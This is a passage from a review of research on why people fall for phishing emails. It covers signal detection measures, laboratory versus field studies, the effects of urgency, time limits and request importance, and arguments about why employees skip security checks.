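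People don't always act on their judgement. Sommestad and Karlzén describe a case in which a chief security officer warned employees to ignore a phishing email and many then clicked its link, perhaps out of curiosity. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield et al., 2016) compared people's judgements of whether an email was phishing with their choices of what to do with it. Performance differed between the two tasks. Participants chose cautious actions, but their limited ability to recognise phishing still left them vulnerable.

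Repeated clicks alone do not show that clicking has become a habit. University employees who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20.04 per cent of the time, compared with 9.25 per cent for those who had not clicked. Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click itself raised the chance of the next one by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, after allowing for lasting differences between employees and for the training page that each click triggered. Most of the repetition reflected those lasting differences, which could include how carelessly employees read or how many links their jobs involve.

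### Separating skill from caution

Canfield et al. used signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to report one of them. It needs two rates. The hit rate is the proportion of phishing emails that a person calls phishing, and the false alarm rate is the proportion of legitimate emails that she calls phishing. From these the researcher calculates discrimination (d′) and response bias (c):

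*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

*c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]*

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. Someone guessing has a d′ of 0, and a higher d′ means better discrimination. When phishing is the signal, as in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, a positive c means the person leans towards calling emails legitimate, and a negative c means they lean towards calling them phishing.

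| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 8% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −0.84 | −1.41 |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| c | 0 | 0.58 |

The two readers have nearly the same skill. Reader B misses twice as many phishing emails because she wants stronger evidence before she calls a message phishing. A security team that counted only misses might send her on a course about forged addresses. If she then scored 80 and 20 per cent, like Reader A, the course would look like a success, but her d′ would have barely changed. She would be more suspicious of all her mail and would wrongly flag two and a half times as many genuine messages.

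Canfield and Fischhoff (2018) concluded in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* that interventions on response bias bring a greater net benefit than interventions on discrimination. The choice between them depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a delayed invoice, and a team can't weigh the two without measuring how often each happens.

Neither d′ nor c measures careful reading. A reader can reach a high d′ by checking slowly or by using one good shortcut, such as always looking at the sender's domain. If news of an audit lowers c but doesn't change d′, people have become more suspicious but may not be reading more closely. A rise in d′ would be more consistent with closer reading, though the researcher would still want a separate measure of how closely people read.

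A hit rate of 0 or 100 per cent gives an infinite z, so researchers have to adjust extreme scores, which are common when each person sees only a few emails. The standard formulas also assume that phishing and legitimate emails vary equally in how suspicious they look. *Signal Detection Theory (SDT) Is Effective for Modeling User Behavior* (2018) set out to examine whether that assumption is safe for phishing.

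### Sorting tasks and simulated attacks at work

A simulated attack normally yields neither d′ nor c, because the researcher sends only phishing emails and so sees no false alarms, but laboratory sorting tasks yield both. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), each participant labelled 85 legitimate and 84 phishing emails and rated her confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. These ratings approximate the actual confidence in Chaiken's rule, but because she gave them after each judgement, they measure her confidence when she stopped and do not show how confident she had wanted to be.

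In *SoK*, a review of 45 papers, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2022) point out that people who know they are in a study may be more cautious than usual for that reason, or less cautious because nothing bad will happen if they are wrong. People behave as they normally do in a simulated attack, but the researcher gets only a few responses from each person and cannot control whether that person was busy, on holiday or protected by a spam filter.

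In a sorting task, people also have to judge whether each email is genuine, which the office worker might never think to do. Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of this in *The design of phishing studies*. They had 117 people deal with emails in a role play, and only half knew that the study was about phishing. The informed half told phishing from genuine emails significantly better. Knowing the purpose can therefore improve people's discrimination as well as make them more suspicious, so a researcher can't correct for it just by adjusting c.

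Researchers have tried to reduce the effect. *Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors* (2026) told participants on the test's opening page that legitimate and malicious messages would arrive at random. Participants still had to judge whether each of ten emails was fraudulent, so they were looking for fraud from the start. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) instead had participants play an employee with 14 emails to manage, 3 of which were phishing.

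That mix is also less artificial than the usual half and half. Hakim, Ebner and colleagues (2020), in *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)*, cite an estimate that about 1 in 392 emails is phishing. At that rate, 3,920 emails would include 10 phishing messages. Reader A would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag 782 genuine messages, while Reader B would catch 6 and wrongly flag about 313. Nobody could keep flagging as many genuine messages as Reader A for long, so her neutral c in a laboratory may be a poor guide to how she treats her own inbox.

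*The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* acknowledges as limitations that it used an equal mix, told participants the aim and gave them unlimited time. Canfield et al. varied whether they told people the proportion of phishing emails, and performance did not change. But reading that phishing is rare is different from going weeks without seeing any, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mix affects performance. A realistic mix also makes each person's score less precise, because it contains few phishing emails. With three, the only possible hit rates are 0, 33, 67 and 100 per cent.

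How well laboratory results apply in the office depends on what the researcher is comparing. Hakim and colleagues had 97 students rate how suspicious 160 emails looked. Some of the emails came from an earlier field experiment on different people, who had not expected phishing. The students rated the emails that had drawn more clicks in the field as less suspicious, which supports using laboratory studies to compare messages.

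The evidence for using test scores to compare people is weaker. In *Replication*, Canfield et al. (2017) compared participants' scores on a detection task with security records from their own computers, and found no relation to the presence of malicious software, files or web addresses. Sommestad and Karlzén found a relation between performance on paper scenarios and susceptibility in the field in only one of three tests. Researchers have therefore not established that employers can use a sorting test to decide which employees are safe.

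### Luo and colleagues' model and the quality of the evidence

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Investigating phishing victimization with the Heuristic-Systematic model*, built a theory of phishing on Chaiken's model and presented an "exploratory experiment" to validate it. According to Shang and colleagues' summary, they proposed that time pressure may weaken the effect of a message's arguments and strengthen the effects of a credible source and of what other people are doing. Hakim and colleagues list the experiment among those that sent phishing emails to people who did not expect them. Such an experiment can show that one message draws more responses than another, but attributing the difference to heuristic processing also requires a measure of processing that doesn't depend on the response.

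Only 3 of the 17 studies in Shang and colleagues' review gave data linking both modes of processing to an outcome, and their results differ on which mode matters. In a South African study, heuristic processing predicted susceptibility (a path coefficient of 0.287) and systematic processing did not (−0.005). In another, systematic processing reduced trust in the phishing message (−0.27), while the effect of heuristic processing was small and not statistically significant (0.13). The third linked systematic processing to greater suspicion in both of its samples, but heuristic processing to less suspicion in only one. The review's conclusion that heuristic processing is associated with victimisation is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it.

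The evidence on susceptibility in general has similar gaps. In a literature search in March 2019, Sommestad and Karlzén found 48 papers on field experiments, with a mean susceptibility of 21 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 19 to 24). Susceptibility varied more than this narrow interval suggests. Average rates ranged from 4 to 68 per cent across different kinds of test, and chance explained almost none of the variation between studies. The 21 per cent mean is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many staff in a particular office would fall for an attack.

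Comparing success rates from different studies can reverse a result. Across the pooled studies, phishing emails that seemed to come from strangers succeeded 36 per cent of the time, and those that seemed to come from trusted senders 20 per cent. But in one experiment that varied the sender directly, 72 per cent of people fell for a message from someone they knew and 16 per cent for one from a stranger. The experiment is better evidence because the pooled studies also differed in their recipients, cover stories and requests.

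Few of the 48 papers had the safeguards that would help explain such differences. Ten checked that the emails had arrived, and five checked that anyone had read them. Eight clearly described a control group, and none registered its design in advance.

When Baki and Verma tried to combine results in *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021), they also found that 45 of the 82 studies they considered lacked the data needed to calculate an effect size, which measures how large a difference is. A later reviewer cannot average results from a paper that reports only that one group was "significantly" more susceptible. Zhuo and colleagues likewise complained in their 2022 review that the literature almost never reported effect sizes.

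Newer work has more variables and larger samples. *An Integrative Model of Phishing Susceptibility* (Yuxiao Luo, Yazdanmehr and Kumar, 2025; the 2013 model is Xin Luo's) drew 47 constructs from 70 earlier studies. The Walmart test and the university logs are far larger than the typical field experiment before 2019, which had about 250 participants. But larger samples don't solve the problem of measuring how people read. Fewer than 6 per cent of the Walmart employees answered the follow-up survey, and they may read their mail more or less carefully than the rest.

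The older reviews also show a research gap that matters particularly for the motivated tactician model, which explains much of people's behaviour by their circumstances. Of the 140 statistical tests that Sommestad and Karlzén collected, 116 concerned characteristics of the recipient, such as personality, age or knowledge, and most of these gave insignificant or mixed results. Only one concerned the situation alone, and it tested a browser warning. Zhuo and colleagues found the same shortage of research on the circumstances in which people check their email.

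## What urgency does

Researchers have tested urgency in several experiments. The word can mean time pressure, urgency cues, or the reader's alarm at a threatened loss or punishment.

The office worker can experience an urgency cue, time pressure or alarm without the other two. If nobody enforces the noon deadline in her invoice email, it is only an urgency cue. If she opens the email at 11:57 with a taxi waiting outside, she is under time pressure however the email is worded. An email about a strange login to her bank account may alarm her even if it sets no deadline.

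In his Cardiff University doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Load and Subjective Time Pressure*, Raywood-Burke (2023) similarly distinguishes objective time pressure, such as having five minutes for a task, from subjective time pressure, the stress and sense of urgency that come from how a person perceives time. He counts urgent wording as a source of subjective pressure. A model still needs to separate the wording from the feeling, because a reader can notice a deadline without feeling any urgency.

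### Four rival predictions

Under a real time limit, a reader may have to decide about an email before she is as confident as she wants to be. She makes fewer checks, so she should be worse at telling phishing from genuine mail (a lower d′). A lower d′ does not imply that she also becomes more trusting.

Urgent or threatening wording could instead make a reader read for longer and check more, because someone who believes she may lose her account has more reason to judge the message correctly. But she may spend the extra effort on the threat itself, working out what she would lose, how long she has and where to click, and still miss the forged address.

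Readers may also have learned, from training or experience, that fraudsters press people to act quickly. Readers who know this can treat an urgent tone as a cue that the message is phishing, and act on that cue with hardly any thought.

| Possible effect of urgency | Reading time | Attention to the sender's address | Telling phishing from genuine mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the time available | Shorter | Less | Worse |
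| Raises the stakes | Longer | More | Better, if the reader can recognise a forgery |
| Fixes attention on the urgent words | The same or longer | Less | Worse, even with plenty of time |
| Acts as a warning sign | Possibly shorter | No particular change | Better only if phishing is urgent more often than genuine mail is |

Longer reading fits two of these predictions, so a researcher who measures only how much people think cannot tell them apart.

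That problem affects the best-known result suggesting that urgency makes people think more. In *Why do people get phished?* (2011), Arun Vishwanath and colleagues studied a group whom real phishers had targeted, to test a model of how people process phishing emails. People mostly processed the emails superficially and relied on simple cues, but urgency cues led them to process more. The researchers suggested that this extra processing might distract readers from the signs of fraud. If so, the result favours the third prediction, but the extra processing alone would fit the second just as well.

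The model explained nearly half of the variation in people's susceptibility, but it also included email volume, media habits and confidence with computers, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of urgency. Because the study compared individuals, the influence could also run the other way, with people who read more closely being more likely to notice the urgent wording.

*Off the Hook! Who Gets Phished and Why* (2011), a University at Buffalo press release about the study, lists receiving a lot of email as one factor that makes people more susceptible to phishing. People who receive more email have less time for each message, so this finding may have more to do with time pressure than with the wording of the messages.

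### Where readers look

Eye tracking can show whether urgent words draw attention away from the rest of an email. McAlaney and Hills recorded the eye movements of 22 psychology undergraduates as they viewed 32 emails in random order. Each student saw each email for ten seconds, then rated its trustworthiness on an eight-point scale. The researchers wrote four types of email, built around urgency, a threat, financial information or a misspelling in the sender's address. Half the emails of each type contained the suspicious feature, and the other half were matched versions without it.

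On average, the students first looked at urgent words after 1.4 seconds and at threatening words after 1.6 seconds. They took 3.7 seconds to reach financial information and 4.9 seconds to reach misspellings. If people read their own mail in the same order, someone who gives an email three seconds will usually see the deadline and miss the misspelt address. Urgent wording could then harm a hurried reader more than an unhurried one.

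However, the evidence about order is not entirely clear. The paper also reports each feature's average position in the viewing sequence, which was 4.6 for the urgent words and 3.2 for the misspellings. Those numbers would normally mean that students looked at the misspellings sooner, but McAlaney and Hills take both measures to show that students looked at the urgent words first.

The students looked at the suspicious features more often than chance would predict, given the features' size on the screen, but spent less time on them in total. Suspicious features did not significantly change how long they spent on the other parts of the email (p = .81). This is only weak evidence against the idea that urgent words take attention from everything else, because the test combined all four types of email and didn't single out the sender's address. Every email stayed on screen for exactly ten seconds,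 so the experiment couldn't show whether urgency makes people read for longer or stop sooner.

Viewing time did not predict trust either. Its correlation with the ratings was −0.26 for urgent words and 0.10 for threatening words, and neither was significant. With so few students, a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.43 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

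The students trusted the threat and misspelling emails less than the urgency and financial ones. This doesn't show that threatening language lowers trust, because the comparison includes the matched versions that contained no threat. When McAlaney and Hills compared emails with and without each feature, only misspellings reliably lowered trust. Urgent wording had no detectable effect in either direction, so this result does not support the prediction that readers treat it as a warning sign.

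McAlaney and Hills state that the students trusted emails with suspicious features less, but the overall mean ratings they report are 5.27 with the features and 4.83 without. On a scale that runs up to "highly trustworthy", those means indicate that the students trusted the suspicious emails more. The researchers may have swapped the two figures or reversed the scale when scoring it. A modeller should not use the overall means until someone has established which.

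Another assumption behind the distraction argument is that people who look at the sender's address are more likely to catch the fraud. Conway, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Forest or trees?* with 87 people, who had to click on each part of an email to see it. Neither checking the sender's address nor any other viewing pattern was associated with better detection of phishing. This appears to conflict with the earlier eye-tracking result, cited by Zhuo and colleagues, that people who successfully detected phishing looked longer at the header. One possible reason is that an address helps only readers who know what it should be.

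Conway and colleagues speculate that people judge a phishing email by their overall impression of it. If that is right, urgent wording could mislead a reader by changing that impression, even if she looks at every part of the email.

### Real limits on time

There is better evidence that time pressure does harm, though the effect may be small. Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, asked 224 students and staff to judge 18 phishing and 18 genuine emails. They randomly assigned some participants a five-minute limit for the whole set, about eight seconds per email. The others worked at their own pace and took 10 to 15 minutes.

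Mean d′ was 1.00 with the time limit and 1.19 without it. At those values, a reader with no leaning towards either answer would catch 69 per cent of phishing emails with the limit and 72 per cent without it. The result supports the first prediction, but because the researchers imposed the limit, it doesn't show that people who choose to answer quickly make more mistakes. A quick answer can also come from skill.

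An earlier experiment by Yan and Gozu had a similar result. Participants who had to answer at first glance identified fewer fraudulent emails than those told to read carefully. But Yan and Gozu used only phishing emails, so the careful readers may simply have been more suspicious of every email. Jones and colleagues addressed this problem by including genuine emails and calculating d′.

Their participants could still spend less of the five minutes on obvious emails and more on doubtful ones. In her University of Adelaide honours thesis, *The Relationship Between Social Persuasion Strategies, Phishing Features and Email Exposure Time*, Tanvir (2020) prevented this by showing each email for a fixed time. Her 136 participants played a professor's assistant and sorted 60 emails into ten categories, such as teaching, banking and phishing. Twenty were phishing emails, but nobody told the participants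 that the study was about fraud.

Half of the participants saw each email for 7 seconds and half for 15. Tanvir measured discrimination by subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate, so guessing gives 0 and perfect performance gives 1. The mean score was 0.10 in the 7-second group and 0.21 in the 15-second group. Both groups did poorly, as one might expect of people who weren't looking for phishing, but the extra eight seconds roughly doubled the score. The time limit applied only to reading, because participants chose a category after the email had disappeared.

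One of Raywood-Burke's experiments seems to contradict these two. He gave 270 people 30 workplace emails and a limit of 13, 19.5, 26, 32.5 or 39 seconds for each. The middle value was the average time people had taken in his previous experiment. For each email, participants judged how likely it was to be genuine and decided whether to respond. The time limit significantly affected the decision for only two of the 30 emails, in opposite directions, and the judged probability for only one. Thirty tests at the usual significance cutoff would produce one or two such differences by chance.

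Raywood-Burke suggests that the time limits may not have been tight enough, but the emails were 100 to 150 words long, and few people can read that much and answer two questions in 13 seconds. A more likely explanation is that participants with more time had little more to check, because the emails were plain text with no sender's address or link.

He could record how often people responded but not how often they were right, because nothing in the emails settled whether they were phishing. If hurried readers respond to more phishing emails and fewer genuine ones, their d′ falls, but their overall response rate may stay the same. His result is therefore compatible with the other two, and suggests that a time limit makes people less accurate without making them more willing to respond.

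Jones and colleagues also tested something close to what Kruglanski and Webster call urgency, the inclination to reach closure as soon as possible. They gave 120 of their participants a questionnaire on the need for closure, and the scores had almost no correlation with d′ (−0.06). A general dislike of open questions does not seem to have the same effect as time pressure. However, a questionnaire about someone's usual tendencies may not measure how much they want to be done with a particular email.

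### Urgent wording depends on the request

Raywood-Burke used the same 30 emails in three experiments, and only the last set a time limit. The first had 255 participants and the second 271. Each email made one of five kinds of request, and used either no persuasion technique or urgency, authority, scarcity or a combination of these. The table shows how the percentage of people who chose to respond changed when the email contained urgent wording, compared with the email that used no technique.

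| Request | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment, with time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act to avoid losing leave or pay | +27.8 | +26.2 | +23.6 |
| Attend a conference | +11.7 | +13.6 | +10.4 |
| Confirm or review a purchase order | +7.8 | +4.5 | +13.7 |
| Act to keep access to an account | +6.3 | +4.1 | +3.3 |
| Answer a survey | −19.6 | −21.8 | −11.4 |

Urgent wording changed people's beliefs as well as their decisions. In the second experiment, it raised the average judged probability that the leave-and-pay email was genuine from 59 to 72 per cent, but lowered it for the survey email from 67 to 51 per cent. Participants seem to have treated the deadline as evidence, judging whether it suited the request. Payroll departments do have deadlines, but an urgent survey is odd. The survey result fits the prediction that urgency acts as a warning sign, but the results for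 the other four requests show that readers don't treat all urgent mail as suspicious.

The pattern held in three samples, but it rests on only five pairs of emails, each pair making the same request with and without urgent wording. Other differences between the emails in a pair could account for part of the change. The emails that combined techniques are even harder to interpret. The survey email with both authority and urgency drew responses from 93 per cent of people in the first experiment, 41 per cent in the second and 84 per cent in the third. Such a large swing for the same text may come from an error in the data.

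Tanvir's thesis tests whether persuasive wording works better on hurried readers. Her participants discriminated about equally well when emails used scarcity or authority (0.21) and when they used no technique (0.20). They did worse when emails offered a favour or mentioned what other people had done (0.09). The similarity between the first two scores doesn't fit Tanvir's expectation that people would recognise scarcity and authority easily because phishers use them so often. If they did, they should have done better with those emails than with plain ones.

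The shorter viewing time lowered discrimination by a similar amount whatever the persuasion technique. This is some evidence against the idea that urgent wording is especially dangerous to someone short of time, but it is not strong, because Tanvir's scarcity emails did not test urgent wording alone. Her supervisors, Auton and Sturman, have since studied the same combination of persuasion principles and time constraints in *Persuasion under pressure* (2025).

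None of these experiments measured alarm directly. Raywood-Burke's account-access emails come close, since they all warned of a loss. His participants gave them roughly an even chance of being genuine, and urgent wording made little difference. But the leave-and-pay emails also warned of a loss, and urgent wording had its largest effect on those. A threatened loss is evidently not enough to predict what people will do, and without a measure of alarm we can't tell whether either kind of email frightened anyone.

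### How to code urgency

A modeller should record the time limit, the wording and the alarm as separate variables, because they can have opposite effects and a single urgency score would combine them. The invoice email that arrives at 11:20 contains an urgency cue, but it sets no time limit if nobody enforces its deadline. If the worker has to leave for a meeting at 11:25, the time limit is five minutes, whether or not the email states a deadline.

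The model should include the real time limit, measured in seconds or minutes, and this limit should mainly affect d′. The results of Jones and colleagues and of Tanvir justify a negative effect. The effect should shrink towards zero when the email contains nothing the reader could check with more time, as in Raywood-Burke's experiment.

A model needs at least two entries for wording, one for whether the email demands a quick response and one for how normal that demand is for the request. Urgent wording raised responses by an average of 5 to 8 percentage points across Raywood-Burke's five requests. A model that used this average would predict the wrong direction of effect for the survey request and badly underestimate the effect for the leave and pay requests. To measure how normal a deadline is, the modeller can show the requests to a separate group and ask how often they receive genuine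 ones with such a deadline. Asking the participants after they have responded would let their decisions influence their answers.

The coder also has to separate urgency from scarcity. Many researchers use the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of persuasion, which include scarcity but don't list urgency separately. *Cognition, affect, and intuition as predictors of susceptibility to persuasion* (Abuelezz, Barhamgi and colleagues, 2026) uses these principles in its scenarios. "Only three places left" and "reply within 24 hours" can both count as scarcity, although only the second limits time. Raywood-Burke split the category for this reason, and anyone who reuses older data should read the original messages and do the same.

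To learn whether urgent wording changes d′ or only c, the researcher should put the same urgent sentence into phishing and genuine emails.

Alarm has to be measured in the reader, for example with a short rating taken before she learns whether the email was genuine. There is some reason to expect alarm to affect her response. Raywood-Burke cites an experiment by Trang and Nastjuk in which tighter time limits increased people's stress about time, and greater stress was associated with less compliance with security policy. That experiment concerned workplace rules, so it gives little guidance on the size of the effect for a phishing email. For now, a modeller should allow the effect of alarm to be positive, negative or zero.

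## What importance does

A warning about her bank account alarms the office worker because she values the account, so an alarming email is usually important to the reader too. Both the motivated tactician model and the sufficiency threshold imply that people think harder about what matters to them. This doesn't give a single prediction for phishing, because a reader can care a lot about an email's request without caring whether the email is real.

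### The request and the check

Suppose the supplier has threatened to stop deliveries tomorrow, and the worker's manager has asked her twice about the invoice. When the email arrives, she compares the amount with the purchase order, picks the right cost code and makes sure the payment will go out today. This is careful work, but none of it would reveal a forged sender, because the importance she gives the request doesn't extend to checking whether it is genuine.

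An employee receives an invoice for a $40 software subscription that nobody would miss, just after a firm in the same building lost money to a fake invoice. Although she has little interest in the subscription and may never find out what it is for, she cares a lot about checking the request, so she phones finance.

She has a separate sufficiency threshold for each question. With her manager waiting, she might want a confidence of 90 that the payment is correct but only 50 that the email came from finance. If the logo and the sender's name put her at 55 about the sender, she has no confidence gap there, however closely she reads the rest. The auditors in the earlier example will make her check the sender only if she expects them to ask whether the requests were genuine. If she expects questions about amounts and cost codes, she will study those.

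### Importance in persuasion experiments

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) played 145 University of Missouri students a recorded proposal that final-year students should have to pass an exam in their main subject. Half the students believed the change could come the next year and affect them, and the other half believed it would come in ten years. The proposal supposedly came from either a class at a local high school or a national commission led by a Princeton professor. It contained either eight strong arguments, which relied on statistics and other data, or eight weak ones, which relied more on opinion and examples.

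The table shows the students' mean attitudes in standardised units, with higher numbers for more favourable attitudes.

| Arguments and source | Change next year | Change in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert source | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, non-expert source | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, expert source | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, non-expert source | −0.58 | −0.64 |

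Among students whom the change could affect, strong arguments raised attitudes by about 1.1 units on average compared with weak ones, and an expert source raised them by only about 0.1. Among the other students, an expert source raised them by about 0.7 and strong arguments by about 0.3. The tests of whether personal relevance changed these effects were both significant, unlike those in Chaiken's first experiment. Petty and colleagues also avoided a weakness in her design. She had varied the number of arguments, so a long list could impress a student who hadn't thought about anything on it.

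The students also rated how qualified the proposal's author was, on an 11-point scale. The expert source scored 6.8 and the non-expert 5.7, but the quality of the arguments made a bigger difference, with the source scoring 7.6 when they were strong and 4.9 when they were weak. Good content made the source look more credible, and an email with a real purchase order number and the right tone may likewise convince a careful reader that its sender works in finance.

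Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a 1994 experiment in which Chaiken and Maheswaran varied importance in a different way. Participants read a description of a new telephone answering machine. Some learned that they were among a few people giving opinions, that their views would count heavily and that the machine would go on sale in their area. Others learned that they belonged to a large group, that individual opinions mattered little and that the machine would go on sale elsewhere. The description supposedly came from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, or from a promotional pamphlet by the discount store Kmart. The description's arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture.

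When the task was unimportant, the source's credibility alone determined people's attitudes, whatever the description contained. When the task was important, people responded to clear arguments, which outweighed the source if the two disagreed. But when the arguments were ambiguous, the source influenced what people thought as they read. The same mixed description prompted more favourable thoughts under the magazine's name than under the store's.

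A fraudster who copies a trusted name can therefore influence even careful readers when the content is ambiguous, as with a supplier's new bank details.

Unambiguous content can be worse. In these experiments, strong arguments were evidence about the policy or product that participants had to judge. The office worker has to judge who sent an email, and the sender chose every word of it. If a fraudster has learned the supplier's name, the usual amount and a real order number, every detail she compares with the order will match, and she will end up more confident than if she had approved the email at a glance. Careful reading protects her only if it leads her to check something the fraudster doesn't control, such as the bank details already on file, or to call a colleague on a number in her own phone.

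Maheswaran and Chaiken found in 1991 that people with an important task read carefully whether or not the information was consistent, while people with an unimportant task did so only when it was inconsistent. Someone who doesn't care about an invoice may therefore still read the email carefully if it has finance's logo but doesn't sound like finance wrote it. Importance should make the most difference to how closely people read a consistent, well-made fake email, which close reading is also least likely to expose.

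### Messages that fit the reader

Field studies have mostly varied what an email offers or threatens, or how well it fits the reader's circumstances, so they provide more evidence about the importance of the request than about that of checking the email.

In *Individual processing of phishing emails*, Harrison, Svetieva and Vishwanath (2016) sent a test phishing email to 194 students at an American university. The email either warned that the student's account would close or offered a refund of $1,210. The sender's name looked like a university address, but the email came from a Gmail account. Within five hours, 91 students (47 per cent) had entered their login details.

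The threat and the refund worked about equally well. This doesn't rule out an effect of importance, because most students would care about either, and nobody received a trivial request for comparison. Of the 113 students who gave usable survey answers, 38.9 per cent recalled the university address and only 6.2 per cent the Gmail address. Nobody noticed the typing errors that the researchers had put in half of the emails. Harrison and colleagues cite work by Markus Jakobsson, who found that people tend to judge whether an email is relevant before they judge whether it is authentic. A reader who does this may start acting on an important request before considering who sent it.

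The paper is inconsistent about how the victims read the email. In the abstract, Harrison and colleagues write that victims paid little attention to the parts of the email but elaborated on it a great deal. In the discussion, they write the reverse. Neither description fits their regression well, because students who elaborated more were less likely to fall for the email, especially if they had also paid attention. The researchers measured elaboration by the length of a student's explanation and attention by recall. Students gave both after learning that the email was fake, so a victim might have written little simply out of embarrassment.

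Hassandoust, Singh and Williams (2020), in *The Role of Contextualization in Users’ Vulnerability to Phishing Attempts*, studied 269 students in New Zealand who received one email about course results from a "college admin" and another about winning an iPad, supposedly from Apple. For the course email, 71.3 per cent clicked the link or went on to submit data, compared with 5.9 per cent for the iPad email.

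Part of that gap arose because 67 per cent of the students never opened the iPad email, compared with 9.3 per cent for the course email. Among those who opened each email, about 79 per cent fell for the course email and 18 per cent for the iPad email. Students fell for the course email despite its three misspellings and Gmail address.

The experiment can't show how much of this difference was due to importance. The emails also differed in their apparent sender and in plausibility, since an unexpected prize is a familiar fraud. All the students received the course email first, which may have made some of them wary of the next one.

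Hassandoust and colleagues suggest that the importance of the results lowered the students' sufficiency threshold. This contradicts Chaiken's model, in which importance raises the threshold. The conflict disappears if the students had separate thresholds for the request and the sender. They may have badly wanted their results but had no particular wish to be sure about a sender whose name looked right. However, the researchers measured neither threshold. They also report that students who clicked had been suspicious of the email, which suggests that some saw a reason to check and followed the link anyway.

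Other research suggests that the fit between message and reader matters. Goel, Williams and Dincelli (2017), in *Got Phished?*, found that people were more susceptible to messages tailored to their psychological weaknesses, whether the messages appealed to the fear of losing something valuable or the hope of gaining it. *Phishing from the Victim's Perspective*, a blog post by the security company Mimecast, describes research at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which people clicked more when an email's premise suited their job. Those people had often noticed a misspelling or a mismatched link. A reader who wants the request to be genuine has a reason to explain these signs away.

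Zhou and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Contextual Factors in Phishing Victimization* that context could help explain why studies disagree about how demographic factors relate to susceptibility. For example, people waiting for course results are more likely to fall for a test email about those results, whatever their age or sex.

An experiment could separate the two kinds of importance by varying them independently. The researcher would tell half of the participants that a manager is waiting for the payment, and then tell half of each group that they will answer personally for any payment to a fraudster. A waiting manager should make participants spend longer on the amount and the order. Personal responsibility for fraud should make them look outside the email and raise their d′, if an outside check is available.

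### Why people ignore security advice

Security is rarely an employee's main task. The office worker's job is to pay suppliers, and she gets no credit for preventing a fraud. People choose passwords, encrypt files and respond to browser warnings under the same conditions, usually while trying to get something else done. *Comply or die is dead* draws on interviews with 126 employees about why they did not follow their organisations' security policies, and reports that employees saw a conflict between security and productive work.

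Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that it can be rational to ignore security advice. Everyone who follows the advice pays for it in time, often every day, but it can only benefit the few who would otherwise become victims. By his rule, advice is worthwhile only if:

*cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm*

Herley uses an estimate that 0.37 per cent of users fall victim to phishing each year, and supposes that each victim loses ten hours sorting out the problem. That averages about 2.2 minutes per user per year. Reading web addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times what the average user would save even if the habit prevented every attack.

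A calculation in money gives a similar answer. Herley put direct US phishing losses at $60 million a year, which is 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online, or less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. Banks usually refunded the victims. He made the same case about passwords and certificate warnings, which browsers show when they cannot confirm a website's identity. A typical user had 25 accounts and used each password on about four sites, so a different password for every account would mean remembering nearly four times as many. He could find no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved a user from harm.

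Herley doesn't conclude that the advice is bad or that people should ignore security policies. His figures describe American consumers in 2009, and he acknowledges that data on actual harm were scarce. He also compares averages, but people can reasonably pay more than their average loss to avoid a rare disaster, as they do when they buy insurance.

The calculation is different for an employee who approves payments. Suppose that a phone call to finance takes two minutes, which costs the company $1 in wages, and that the invoice is for $8,000. If the call would reliably expose a fake, it is worth making when more than 1 in 8,000 such requests is fraudulent. An estimated 1 email in 392 is phishing, which is about twenty times the break-even rate, although that estimate covers all kinds of email and the rate for invoice requests could be quite different. Herley himself recommends aiming education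 at the people most at risk.

However, the company would lose the $8,000, while the worker would have to make the call and face her impatient manager. A check can therefore be worthwhile for the company but not for her, in which case Herley's reasoning may correctly predict that she won't check.

Recent data also suggest that employers shouldn't rely on Herley's victim rate of 0.37 per cent per person per year. In the university logs that Hydari and colleagues published in 2026, employees submitted login details in response to 2.99 per cent of the simulated emails that asked for them. We can't compare the two rates directly because the second is per email, but an employee who receives several such emails a year could easily face a higher risk than Herley assumed.

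People who ignore security advice may not have weighed its benefits against the effort it takes. Herley treats their behaviour as evidence that they judged the advice not worth the effort, but a cognitive miser who had never weighed anything would ignore it too. A better test would change the effort a check takes, or the loss from skipping it, and measure whether people check more or less often.

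### Limited effort and good-enough choices

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not comply with security policies. The drawbacks and benefits that employees experienced or expected were key factors in their decisions. The researchers proposed that each employee has a compliance budget, a limited amount of effort she will put into security before she stops complying.

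Herley uses the same idea to explain why advice that is reasonable by itself may fail. Once people have used up their budget, they can follow new advice only by dropping something else. He notes that the US government's cybersecurity tips for users had grown to 51, each with at least a page of text.

The worker may therefore leave the invoice email unchecked for reasons unrelated to the invoice. If she has already changed a password, finished a training module and encrypted a spreadsheet that morning, she may be unwilling to make another security check, even if she has time. Her budget limits how much she is willing to do, which is separate from the limit that mental load places on her attention.

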